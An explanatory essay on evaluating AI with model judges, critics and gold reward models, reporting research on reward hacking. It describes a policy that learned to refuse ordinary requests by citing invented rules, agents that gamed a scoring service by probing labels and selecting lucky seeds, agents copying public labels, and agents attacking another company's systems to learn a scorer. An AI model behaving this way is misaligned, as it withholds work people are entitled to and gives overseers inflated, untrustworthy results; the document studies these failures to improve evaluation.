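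Few developers seem to use commit-first judging. Gozel examined 24 default judge setups in eight popular evaluation frameworks, excluding those for subjective tasks, and found none that used it. Thirteen gave the judge a reference answer, and nine used the weaker instruction to work through the problem with the answer in view. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, so has an interest in finding faults, but has published the material needed to check these counts.

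### How many true labels can a judge save?

Using a judge's answers as the answer key is particularly risky when the model under evaluation is better than the judge. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets those 80 and 10 others right, while model B gets those 80 and 15 others right. Graded against the judge's answers, A scores 90 and B only 85, because B disagrees with more of the judge's mistakes. A perfect model would score 80. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that better models always score lower on two-option questions if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does.

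A small number of true labels can correct the bias. The evaluator takes the judge's average score on a large set of answers, uses a labelled sample to measure the judge's average error, and subtracts that error from the score. If the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and its pass rate on 500 labelled ones is 6 points too high, the corrected estimate is 74%. Including the judge's verdicts makes the estimate more precise than using the labels alone, so the evaluator needs fewer labels.

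Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's verdicts can save only a limited share of the ground-truth labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, even the best unbiased method needs at least a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original labels. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so such a method can save at most half of the labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

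For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 correct ones. The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.44, so an evaluation that needed 1,000 labels without the judge would still need about 556 with it.

On exam questions from MMLU and on a chatbot benchmark, using the judges usually reduced the number of labels needed by less than half, and often by much less. The reduction was larger than half only when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

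The theorem assumes that labelled examples are chosen at random and that judging is about as hard as doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could in principle cut the labels needed to a quarter. Debate and critics are meant to make judging easier than doing the task, so the theorem isn't evidence against them. A specially trained judge may also do better, at least until newer models arrive. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, which a later section discusses.

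Labels can also go out of date during training. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) correct for a judge's true and false positive rates, which the latter estimates from a small labelled set. The simplest version of such a correction rearranges the earlier formula for the pass rate:

a = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the rates for Zhou's judge before training, this gives (0.716 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651), or about 0.21, which is correct. But applying the same rates after training gives (0.938 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651), or about 0.92, although the true accuracy was 0.20. The policy had changed which mistakes it made, so the old error rates no longer applied. A developer who wants to correct a judge's scores during training needs fresh labels for the current policy.

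### Gold reward models

Measuring how a policy changes throughout training takes many labels, and people label slowly and inconsistently. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the gold model's scores for the policies rose and then fell, while the proxies' scores kept rising.

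For reinforcement learning, they described the gold score with the formula

R(d) = d × (α − β log d),

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, it reaches 1.8 when d is about 4.5 and is back at zero when d is about 12.

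The later paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) kept the idea but used GPT-4's preferences as the stand-in gold score. It studied methods that train no separate reward model and found that the same formula fitted well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the original experiment as its closest precedent.

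*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge for general requests, such as writing tasks, that have no single correct answer. The gold judge scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning.

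Policies trained with non-reasoning judges followed the familiar pattern, in which the training judge's scores approached 9 and the gold scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising too. Judging by these scores alone, the method appeared to work.

The researchers then read the responses and found that one policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and add text praising its own refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge's instructions already warned about such tricks, and adding more warnings did not help. The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative writing portion of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model, scored 92.4%.

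A judge's agreement with the gold judge did not predict this outcome. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with scoring guidelines written by gpt-oss-120b scored 89.7 for agreement, where 100 is perfect, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet the gold judge gave low scores to the policy trained with the first and high scores to the policies trained with the second. Reasoning judges that had not imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also produced policies with low gold scores. One possible explanation is that imitation passed on the gold judge's errors along with its standards, so a policy that learned to exploit the small judge's errors could also get undeserved high scores from the large one.

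### What a stand-in for truth can certify

A falling gold score is more informative than a rising one. If the gold score falls while the training judge's score rises, the policy has exploited the training judge, because the experimenter defined the gold score as the goal. A rising gold score shows only that the gold judge rates the policy's responses more highly. To conclude that the responses are better, the experimenter also has to show that optimisation has not produced responses that fool the gold judge.

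Using a gold judge from another developer is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will catch the tricks. GPT-4.1 came from outside Liu and colleagues' training setup and still rewarded them, and Zhou's panel of three model families failed too. A different kind of check is a better safeguard, such as running a program against hidden tests or having people read a random sample of responses. A small sample would have been enough for Liu and colleagues, because the refusals were obvious to a human reader.

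The same limit applies to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's proposal to use a stronger model's verdicts where answers are missing. If debate appeared to succeed by that measure, people would still need to inspect the work. On research they can't evaluate themselves, they might miss a trick subtler than refusing to write an essay.

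## What should a critic be trained on?

Researchers have trained critics on four main signals, and each can reward a critic that doesn't help a judge. For example, a critic can reach the right verdict but make up the flaw it cites, or improve the policy's next attempt by giving it the answer. The most convincing systems so far also check whether the cited flaw is real, which requires a person or program that can verify it.

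| Training signal | Who holds the truth | What a critic could learn without becoming useful |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors planted by people | The person who planted the error | To recognise planted errors but miss natural ones, or to make so many complaints that one is right |
| True verdicts on answers | The experimenter, through labels | To reject wrong answers for invented reasons |
| Success in convincing a judge | The experimenter, if only true verdicts earn a reward; nobody, if the critic always argues against the answer | To exploit the judge's weaknesses |
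| Improvement in the revised answer | Whatever scores the revision, such as an answer checker | To hand over the solution, or to get credit for changes the policy would have made anyway |

In the earlier counting problem, the policy answered 301 because it had subtracted the multiples of 10 twice. A critic might correctly reject this solution but give a false reason, such as that there are only 498 even numbers below 1,000. A judge who checked this claim would find that the policy's figure of 499 was correct, and might then accept the incorrect solution.

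### Learning from people's critiques

OpenAI first trained critics by imitation. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained models to reproduce critiques that people had written of short summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them.

Summaries have no answer key, so some of these extra flaws might not have been real. To check, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries and describe the flaw they had hidden in each. Other people then found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of those written with help and 73% of those written without, so the model did not seem to be persuading people to accept many more bad criticisms.

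The study also compared how well a model could detect flaws in summaries with how well it could explain them. The researchers chose the better of two summaries of the same text using either the model's estimate of whether each contained a flaw or how serious people found the model's critiques. The model's estimates led to better choices, and larger models did not close the gap. A model that gives accurate verdicts may therefore still be unable to explain them to a judge, although the result was reversed for addition and for a reading exam.

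### Bugs planted by people

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted errors to train their critic as well as to test it. The critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that reviewed short programs written by ChatGPT.

1. A contractor edits a program to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
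3. The same contractor ranks three model-written critiques and one based on the contractor's own description.
4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and the critic trains to score well with it.

The contractor knows about one real bug in advance and can easily see which critiques mention it. Without a known bug, a contractor may not be able to check an obscure claim or notice what a critique has missed. Contractors agreed with one another more when they had a bug description to refer to. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people graded that comparison.

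On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The models are old, but the method's main weakness is still relevant. CriticGPT invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. Longer lists of complaints are more likely to include the real bug, so rewarding a critic for finding it also encourages false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between catching bugs and raising false alarms by searching over 28 candidate critiques per program, but they did not know which balance would be best for training. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

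The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference is encouraging, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The critiques may also have persuaded some contractors to accept problems that were not real.

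Planted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to spot. A critic trained on them might learn to recognise signs of editing instead of bugs. To test for this, McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell edited programs from untouched ones. Small models struggled, but larger ones did better, so this shortcut may become easier as critics improve.

### A model that plants the errors

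Paying programmers to insert bugs is slow, and a model can do it instead. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained one model to play two roles on grade-school mathematics. It earned rewards for convincing a small verifier, with correct solutions as the "helpful prover" and with incorrect ones as the "sneaky prover". The verifier learned from true labels which solutions were correct, and the prover and verifier trained on different problems. In each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from all earlier provers.

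The verifier only gives a score, so it is a judge and not a critic. But Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to plant errors for training critics. Over the rounds, its errors became subtler and the verifiers harder to fool. People given 45 seconds per solution also got better at judging the helpful prover's work. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax.

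The success of the training also depended on the verifier's size. Training worked when the verifier's pretraining compute was between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's. It was unstable at 1/10,000, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could easily predict its mistakes.

One variant gave the sneaky prover credit for persuasiveness only when its answer was wrong. The results were worse, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles. A verifier could then tell them apart by style without checking any mathematics. The same could happen to a critic that sees errors from only one source.

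### Knowing the truth and convincing a judge of it

In a 2026 Google DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues compared two ways of training a critic with true labels while keeping the policy fixed. One rewarded the critic for correctly classifying the policy's solution as right or wrong, and the other rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the true verdict.

The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge. The two rewards measure different things, so the learning curves can't show how much harder persuasion is. But the classification result shows that the model could recognise correct solutions to these problems, so an inability to do so is unlikely to fully explain its slow progress at persuasion. In earlier experiments, debate helped only when the critic's own verdicts were better than the judge's. The comparison between classification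 and persuasion suggests that even a critic with better verdicts may have trouble convincing the judge.

The judge may be part of the problem. Kenton and colleagues suggest that its verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change, though they did not investigate further. Suppose a judge accepts a wrong solution in seven of eight votes whatever the critic writes. A precise objection and a vague one would then both receive a reward of about 1/8, so training would not favor the precise one. The task is also broader than the critic's usual role in debate, because the critic has to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

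Rewarding a critic only for true verdicts still doesn't require its arguments to be honest. The critic who miscounts the even numbers would get full reward if the judge believed it, because its verdict that 301 is wrong is true. And if the labels can produce an accurate classifier, a developer might use that classifier as the judge. Training a critic to persuade a separate judge makes more sense when the developer wants reasons that someone can check, or doesn't trust the critic's verdict.

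### Self-play with automatic checks

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to find errors planted by another model, the "sneaky generator", which changes one correct step in a mathematical solution. To check that the change matters, a third model, the solver, completes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The critic then judges the step, getting +1 if it catches the error and −1 if it misses it, and the generator gets the opposite reward.

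The solver check is important for training the sneaky generator. With a penalty for harmless changes, 25.4% of the generator's altered steps made the solver fail after one round, compared with 12.1% without it. But the check also rejects real errors that the solver can sometimes recover from, so the critic trains on few of them.

The critic started from a model with 7 billion parameters. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, its score rose as follows:

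| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 62.8% |
| After training on examples filtered with human labels | 70.8% |
| After one round of self-play | 76.8% |
| After two rounds | 77.7% |

Chen and colleagues' claim that their method removes the need for people to label individual steps is true only of the self-play rounds. The starting critic was trained on about 21,800 critiques that the researchers had checked against human labels, and more than half of the total improvement came before self-play began.

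The opponents also had to be well matched. The newest generator won only 13.2% of its games against the newest critic, and training on these games lowered the critic's score to 72.0%. When the researchers paired the new generator with the older critic instead, the generator won 32.5% of the time and the score reached 77.7%.

A critic's average score can rise even when it catches fewer errors. On DeltaBench, which includes longer reasoning, the average rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but the share of errors the critic caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The average rose because the share of correct steps it accepted went from 45.9% to 68.2%. Fewer false alarms are useful, but a judge who relies on the critic to notice errors would hear about fewer of them.

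The reward also depends only on the critic's verdict about the step, so the critic can be rewarded even when its explanation is wrong. When Chen and colleagues used the critic to help other models solve problems, the solver regenerated any step that the critic rejected. With majority voting over five attempts, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 16.7% to 23.3%. The improvement shows that the verdicts were useful, but it provides little evidence about whether the written criticism was correct.

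### Checking the criticism itself

*RLAC* takes a more direct approach and rewards the critic only if the flaw it names is real. When the policy writes a biography, the critic flags one claim as false, and an outside validator checks that claim against Wikipedia. Neither the policy nor the critic sees the ground truth.

The critic saves work because the validator checks only the facts the critic singles out. Training with the critic raised the share of correct facts in an 8-billion-parameter model's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training with checks on every fact reached 86.7% but used 5.7 times as many checks, about 439,000 against 77,000. The same tool provided the training checks and the final score, so an independent check would make the result more convincing.

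*RLAC* also tests whether the critic needs training. In biographies by a smaller model, a fixed critic led to slightly higher factual accuracy than a trained one (82.5% against 81.7%), but the policy achieved this by writing less. It averaged 19.6 correct facts before training, 17.8 after training with the fixed critic, and 21.6 after training with the trained critic. On programming problems, the fixed critic's success at finding failures fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. A policy can therefore learn to avoid a fixed critic's objections without improving much. When the validator gave random answers, accuracy ended up slightly below the starting level, so the method needs a reliable source of truth.

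Mathematical proofs are harder to check this way because there is no encyclopedia of flaws to consult. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with experts, who scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier read the problem and proof, described any flaws and predicted the score. It did not need a reference solution. Its main reward was

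1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

The researchers saw that this had a loophole. If a proof deserved 0, the verifier could predict 0, describe a flaw that did not exist, and still receive the full reward. So they had experts rate the verifier's analyses too, and trained a "meta-verifier" to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a correct score with a worthless explanation would earn nothing.

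The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. A verdict-only reward would miss this kind of improvement. However, the meta-verifier both produced the quality ratings and helped to set the training reward, so some of the increase could come from learning to write analyses that it rates highly, even if they are no better. Expert ratings of new analyses would be stronger evidence.

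Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs and criticise its own work, with the verifier as judge. The reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis.

A model gets 0 for submitting a fatally flawed proof and rating it perfect, 0.24 for submitting such a proof but admitting and correctly explaining the flaw, and 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment. The model therefore gains by being honest about a flaw, but gains much more by fixing it.

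In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and meta-verifier replaced the experts as the source of new labels. The system analysed each proof many times and marked it as flawed if enough analyses reported a problem that the meta-verifier confirmed. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the system gave the proof a score of 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

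The final system also did well when experts graded it, solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In that search, the system accepted a proof early only if it passed 64 checks. If each check independently had a 5% chance of detecting a flaw, at least one would detect it about 96% of the time. But repeating the checks doesn't help with a flaw that the verifier can't detect at all.

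### Rewarding a better revision

A critic can also be rewarded when its critiques lead to better responses. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) has the policy write several revisions after reading a critique. The critic's reward is the share of revisions judged better than the original response. This favours specific, usable advice and does not require a label for the critique itself.

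But a critic also needs to know when to leave an answer alone. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the chance that a correct answer stays correct after criticism from the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. If the original accuracy is *a*, then

new accuracy = a × P(correct stays correct) + (1 − a) × P(wrong becomes correct).

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. If a critic leads the policy to fix 12 of the 30 wrong answers but also to change 14 correct ones to wrong ones, accuracy falls to 68%.

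Several systems therefore train the critic on both true verdicts and whether its advice improves the answer. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards both. *Critique-RL* (2025) first trains the critic to recognise wrong answers and then to help fix them. Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers dropped both the verdict reward and a penalty for moving away from the first-stage critic in the second stage, so the effect of the reward alone is unclear. For website generation, *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found that using the two signals in stages worked better than using either alone or mixing them from the start. A critic that can't yet recognise a good page probably learns little from whether its advice worked.

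Checking whether a critique leads to a better answer can also help expose bad reasoning behind a correct verdict. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes critiques with wrong intermediate steps but correct conclusions. Adding a reward based on several revisions made the trained models better at both solving and criticising. This reward reduces the problem but can't remove it, because a policy told that its answer is wrong may find the real error by itself.

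### Critiques that contain the answer

Improvement is an especially misleading signal if the critic has seen the reference answer. The critic can tell the policy "the answer is 400", and the revision will then be correct even if the critic never read the policy's solution. Training then rewards the critic for passing on information it won't have when it supervises a new problem.

Some systems deliberately show the critic the correct answer. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), the critic must restate that answer before explaining what went wrong, because critics sometimes kept to their own wrong answer even after seeing the correct one. This is reasonable for turning labelled examples into lessons for an agent. But because the critic has seen the correct answer, a better answer to the same question wouldn't be evidence that the critic can find errors.

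Most researchers who show the critic an answer try to stop it from passing the answer on. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) scans the feedback and masks anything that reveals the answer, but this can miss less obvious leaks. If the answer is 400, "Add 99 to your result" never mentions it but leaves the policy with only one sum to do. For multiplication questions, *Feedback Friction* (2025) also masks the partial products, since the policy could otherwise add them up to get the final answer.

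It is safer to use the answer only to calculate the reward than to show it to the critic. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared teachers that had no reference, the final answer or a full solution. Teachers with no reference gave away the solution least often, and the difference was largest for smaller models. But a teacher without a reference can still solve the problem itself and state the answer. A correct revision then shows only that the teacher could solve the problem, even though no ground truth leaked. A judge who can't solve it would have two competing answers and no reason to prefer either.

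### Telling criticism from a handed-over solution

The simplest test for whether a critique reveals the answer is to search the critique for it. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) combines a text search with a model that sees the true solution and decides whether the teacher has revealed it. The model can catch paraphrases the search would miss.

*ConvCodeWorld* (2025) used a narrower measure for feedback on programs. It counted how often the feedback mentioned the "ground truth code", a phrase from the feedback model's instructions, and found a rate of 2.5% for GPT-4o. This probably underestimates leakage, because feedback can copy a corrected line without saying where it came from. A more informative test gave the policy the correct code. This produced much higher pass rates than verbal feedback did, so the feedback was probably not just a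 copy of the solution, though it could still have included the one line that mattered.

Tutoring systems build such tests into the reward. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) compares a student model's solutions before and after a conversation, and has a judge look for leaked answers. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) requires the tutor to make no false statements and not to hand over the solution, even by reducing the remaining work to something trivial. If the student improves, the tutor's learning gain is

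(success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before).

A rise from 40% to 70% therefore counts as 0.5, half of the possible improvement. This is a good definition of useful help, but it relies on judges to enforce the conditions. Under enough training pressure, a tutor might learn to give hints that the judges don't recognise as leaks.

A revision can also improve because the policy got another try. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compared critic-guided revisions with new attempts made without a critic, using the same amount of generated text. The critic's guidance led to larger gains throughout training. Saunders and colleagues got weaker results from a similar control. Their critiques helped more than simply asking for a better summary only when the model chose the best of several critiques, and choosing the best of several unguided revisions may have worked even better.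 These controls separate the effect of criticism from the effect of extra attempts, but they don't detect a critic that gives away the answer.

Planted errors are a better test of criticism, because the experimenter can check whether the critique identifies the known flaw. "The answer is 400" would fail, while "you subtracted the multiples of 10 twice" would pass. The test should also include correct solutions, so that a critic can't do well by objecting to everything.

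Experimenters could also give the critic a wrong reference alongside a correct solution, as researchers have done with judges. A critic that then reports an error is probably comparing answers instead of checking the work. The most important test is still to run the critic on new problems without the reference. If it can no longer find errors, its earlier success came from the reference.

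## How do answers leak to the system being optimized?

A system that has never seen a label can gain an advantage similar to that of a critic that has read the reference answer, if it can repeatedly get its score. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents looked for better weak-to-strong training methods with no true labels in their workspaces. Their methods scored far higher than the ones human researchers had tuned, and the best also worked on new tasks. But the agents found four ways to raise their scores without making progress on the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted.

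### Nine agents and a scoring service

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weaker model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Each copy of Claude worked in its own sandbox, an isolated workspace where it could write code and train models, and shared its findings with the others.

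The researchers removed the true labels for the training and test data from the sandboxes. An agent could send its predictions for the test questions to a remote service any number of times, and the service returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison favored the agents because they could invent new methods, while the humans were tuning existing ones.

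Using true scores to search for a method is legitimate if the method then works where nobody has the answers. To test this, the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on two other tasks, judging solutions to mathematics problems and judging programs, and allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human baseline. The second method, which relied heavily on the student's own untrained predictions, scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where those predictions were much weaker.

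When the researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and a dataset of human preferences, their best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post it scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the researchers apparently never tested the highest-scoring method on Sonnet 4. They suspect that they elicited Sonnet's preferences poorly, because they only had it choose A or B in a single token.

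### Four ways around the missing labels

Some patterns in the data revealed the labels. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student always choose that answer. Agreement between answers thus replaced the weak supervision that the experiment was meant to study. Such agreement can be a useful signal in other settings, as it was when Shi and colleagues used it to filter a teacher's labels.

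For the programming task, the researchers collected programs from several language models so that no single model's style would dominate. The agents grouped the programs by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. The researchers had already prevented a similar shortcut by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty.

Out-of-distribution testing, the usual check for shortcuts, did not catch these. Each task had a second test set that differed from the training data, with AIME competition problems for mathematics and harder problems for programming. A model that has learned a quirk of its training data normally does worse on such a set, but the methods that exploited these patterns still scored well. The test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new data. If the researchers sampled the candidate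 solutions in the same way for both sets, making the questions harder would not have removed either pattern.

The agents also got the verdicts on programs directly, by writing tests, running the programs and using the results as labels. The experiment was meant to test whether a weak model can supervise a strong one, and running the code made both models unnecessary, though the same method would be sensible in a coding product.

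The other two leaks came through the scoring service. An agent can change its answer to just one test question and see whether its score rises. When there are only two possible answers, this reveals the label. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 percentage points. One corrected answer then adds 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, or 0.005 of PGR, which is visible in a score with three decimal places. An agent that would have guessed half of the five labels correctly gains only about 0.01 of PGR by learning them all. With unlimited submissions, though, it could learn every label in the test in about 1,000 tries.

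Finally, the agents ran the same training method with many random seeds, which control the chance elements of a training run, and kept the model with the best test score. In the most extreme case, an agent used that model to train a new generation of models and then repeated the process. Wen and colleagues concede that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between models.

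Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries and that the hacks do not invalidate the results. The 0.94 on mathematics supports this, because luck on the chat test would not carry over to a different task. But the researchers also report that the agents found new hacks after they patched the environment, so some hacks may have gone undetected. Disqualifying the obvious cases also doesn't correct for the inflation that comes from picking the highest of many scores.

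An optimiser doesn't need to understand the scoring to find leaks. *LeakBench* (2026) studies systems that build models to predict patients' clinical risks. These models are not allowed to use information recorded after the time of the prediction. A simple program with no language model, which chose variables by their effect on the score, selected the same forbidden information in all ten runs.

### What luck is worth

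Selection raises the best score even when no submission is better than any other. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 submissions, each with a true accuracy of 70% on a test of 1,000 questions, and their errors are independent. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points.

The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the best submission will look about 3.24 × 1.45 ≈ 4.7 points better than it is. If the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, this is a PGR of about 0.23, the same as the best human-tuned method achieved on the chat task.

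| Equally good submissions | Lucky gain, 1,000 questions | As PGR | Lucky gain, 10,000 questions | As PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.11 | 0.7 points | 0.04 |
| 100 | 3.6 points | 0.18 | 1.1 points | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 0.23 | 1.5 points | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 points | 0.28 | 1.8 points | 0.09 |

Capping submissions does little. Cutting them from 1,000 to 100 removes less than a quarter of the gain from luck, while using ten times as many test questions removes about two thirds. Wen and colleagues found that caps suppressed the hacks only when extremely tight, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and used the same hacks.

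The table probably overstates the luck in a real search, because similar methods tend to miss the same questions. If the correlation between any two submissions' scores were 0.75, the gain from luck would be half as large. Luck this large couldn't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily determine which of several good methods comes first.

People who tune a judge face the same problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge prompt tuned on 15 cases agreed with the labels on 80% of those cases, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

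An optimiser can gain more from scores by combining its submissions than by keeping the best one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes such an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The attacker submits many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote, which adds up their slight advantages on the scored questions. With k submissions and n questions, the error in the leaderboard score can grow in proportion to √(k/n), whereas keeping the best random submission makes it grow only in proportion to √(log k / n). In the paper's simulation, the attacker's final answers did much better than chance on the 4,000 questions behind the leaderboard but were right only about half the time on 8,000 others.

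Ordinary data analysis can also leak answers, even when no one intends to cheat. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 10,000 variables that had nothing to do with the labels. They kept variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and a held-out set, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could average better than 50% on new data.

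### When repeated scoring does little harm

Repeated use of a test doesn't always inflate scores this much. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models for eight machine-learning datasets, with up to several hundred rounds of score feedback on each. The models' scores on the validation data stayed close to their scores on data for which the agents never received scores.

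These agents had less to exploit than Anthropic's. They submitted models and did not have the validation examples in their workspaces, so they couldn't change one answer at a time. The validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples for every prediction task, and the prompt only asked the agents to try a range of approaches. When the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. For some of these tasks, the researchers had also made overfitting easier by using less validation data or adding wrong labels.

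Bertran and colleagues attribute the good results to the simplicity of successful methods. A fresh agent given a description of at most 32 tokens, and no access to the validation data, roughly matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A description that short cannot hold the quirks of thousands of examples. The same method can also test for overfitting. When the researchers had encouraged agents to exploit the validation data, fresh agents with a 128-token description failed to reproduce the result at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. The test is less suited to shortcuts like those Anthropic's agents found, because "choose the most common answer" is a very short description.

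Access to the labels seems to matter more than the number of scores. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), 12 of 13 coding agents raised a visible score without improving a hidden one on at least one of the 34 tasks. More capable agents tended to do this more. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), summarising that work, reports 403 such runs in total. In most of them, the agent copied the public labels into its predictions or trained on them. Pressure from the user made agents do this sooner, while an explicit instruction not to use the public labels mostly prevented it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found a related case outside research tasks, in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

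### Isolating the grader

The simplest defence is to keep the answers on a separate machine. Otherwise, agents may read them. In early runs for *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents with access to the file system found cached results from previous evaluations and used the expected answers. Anthropic's agents had no such access, but they had the test questions and could choose every prediction they submitted.

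Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) closed this gap in a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of small models. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, and a separate evaluator tested the models on questions the agents never saw. Before training, another copy of Claude read the agents' code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The researchers also checked whether the improvement was general, using an additional benchmark they never mentioned to the agents.

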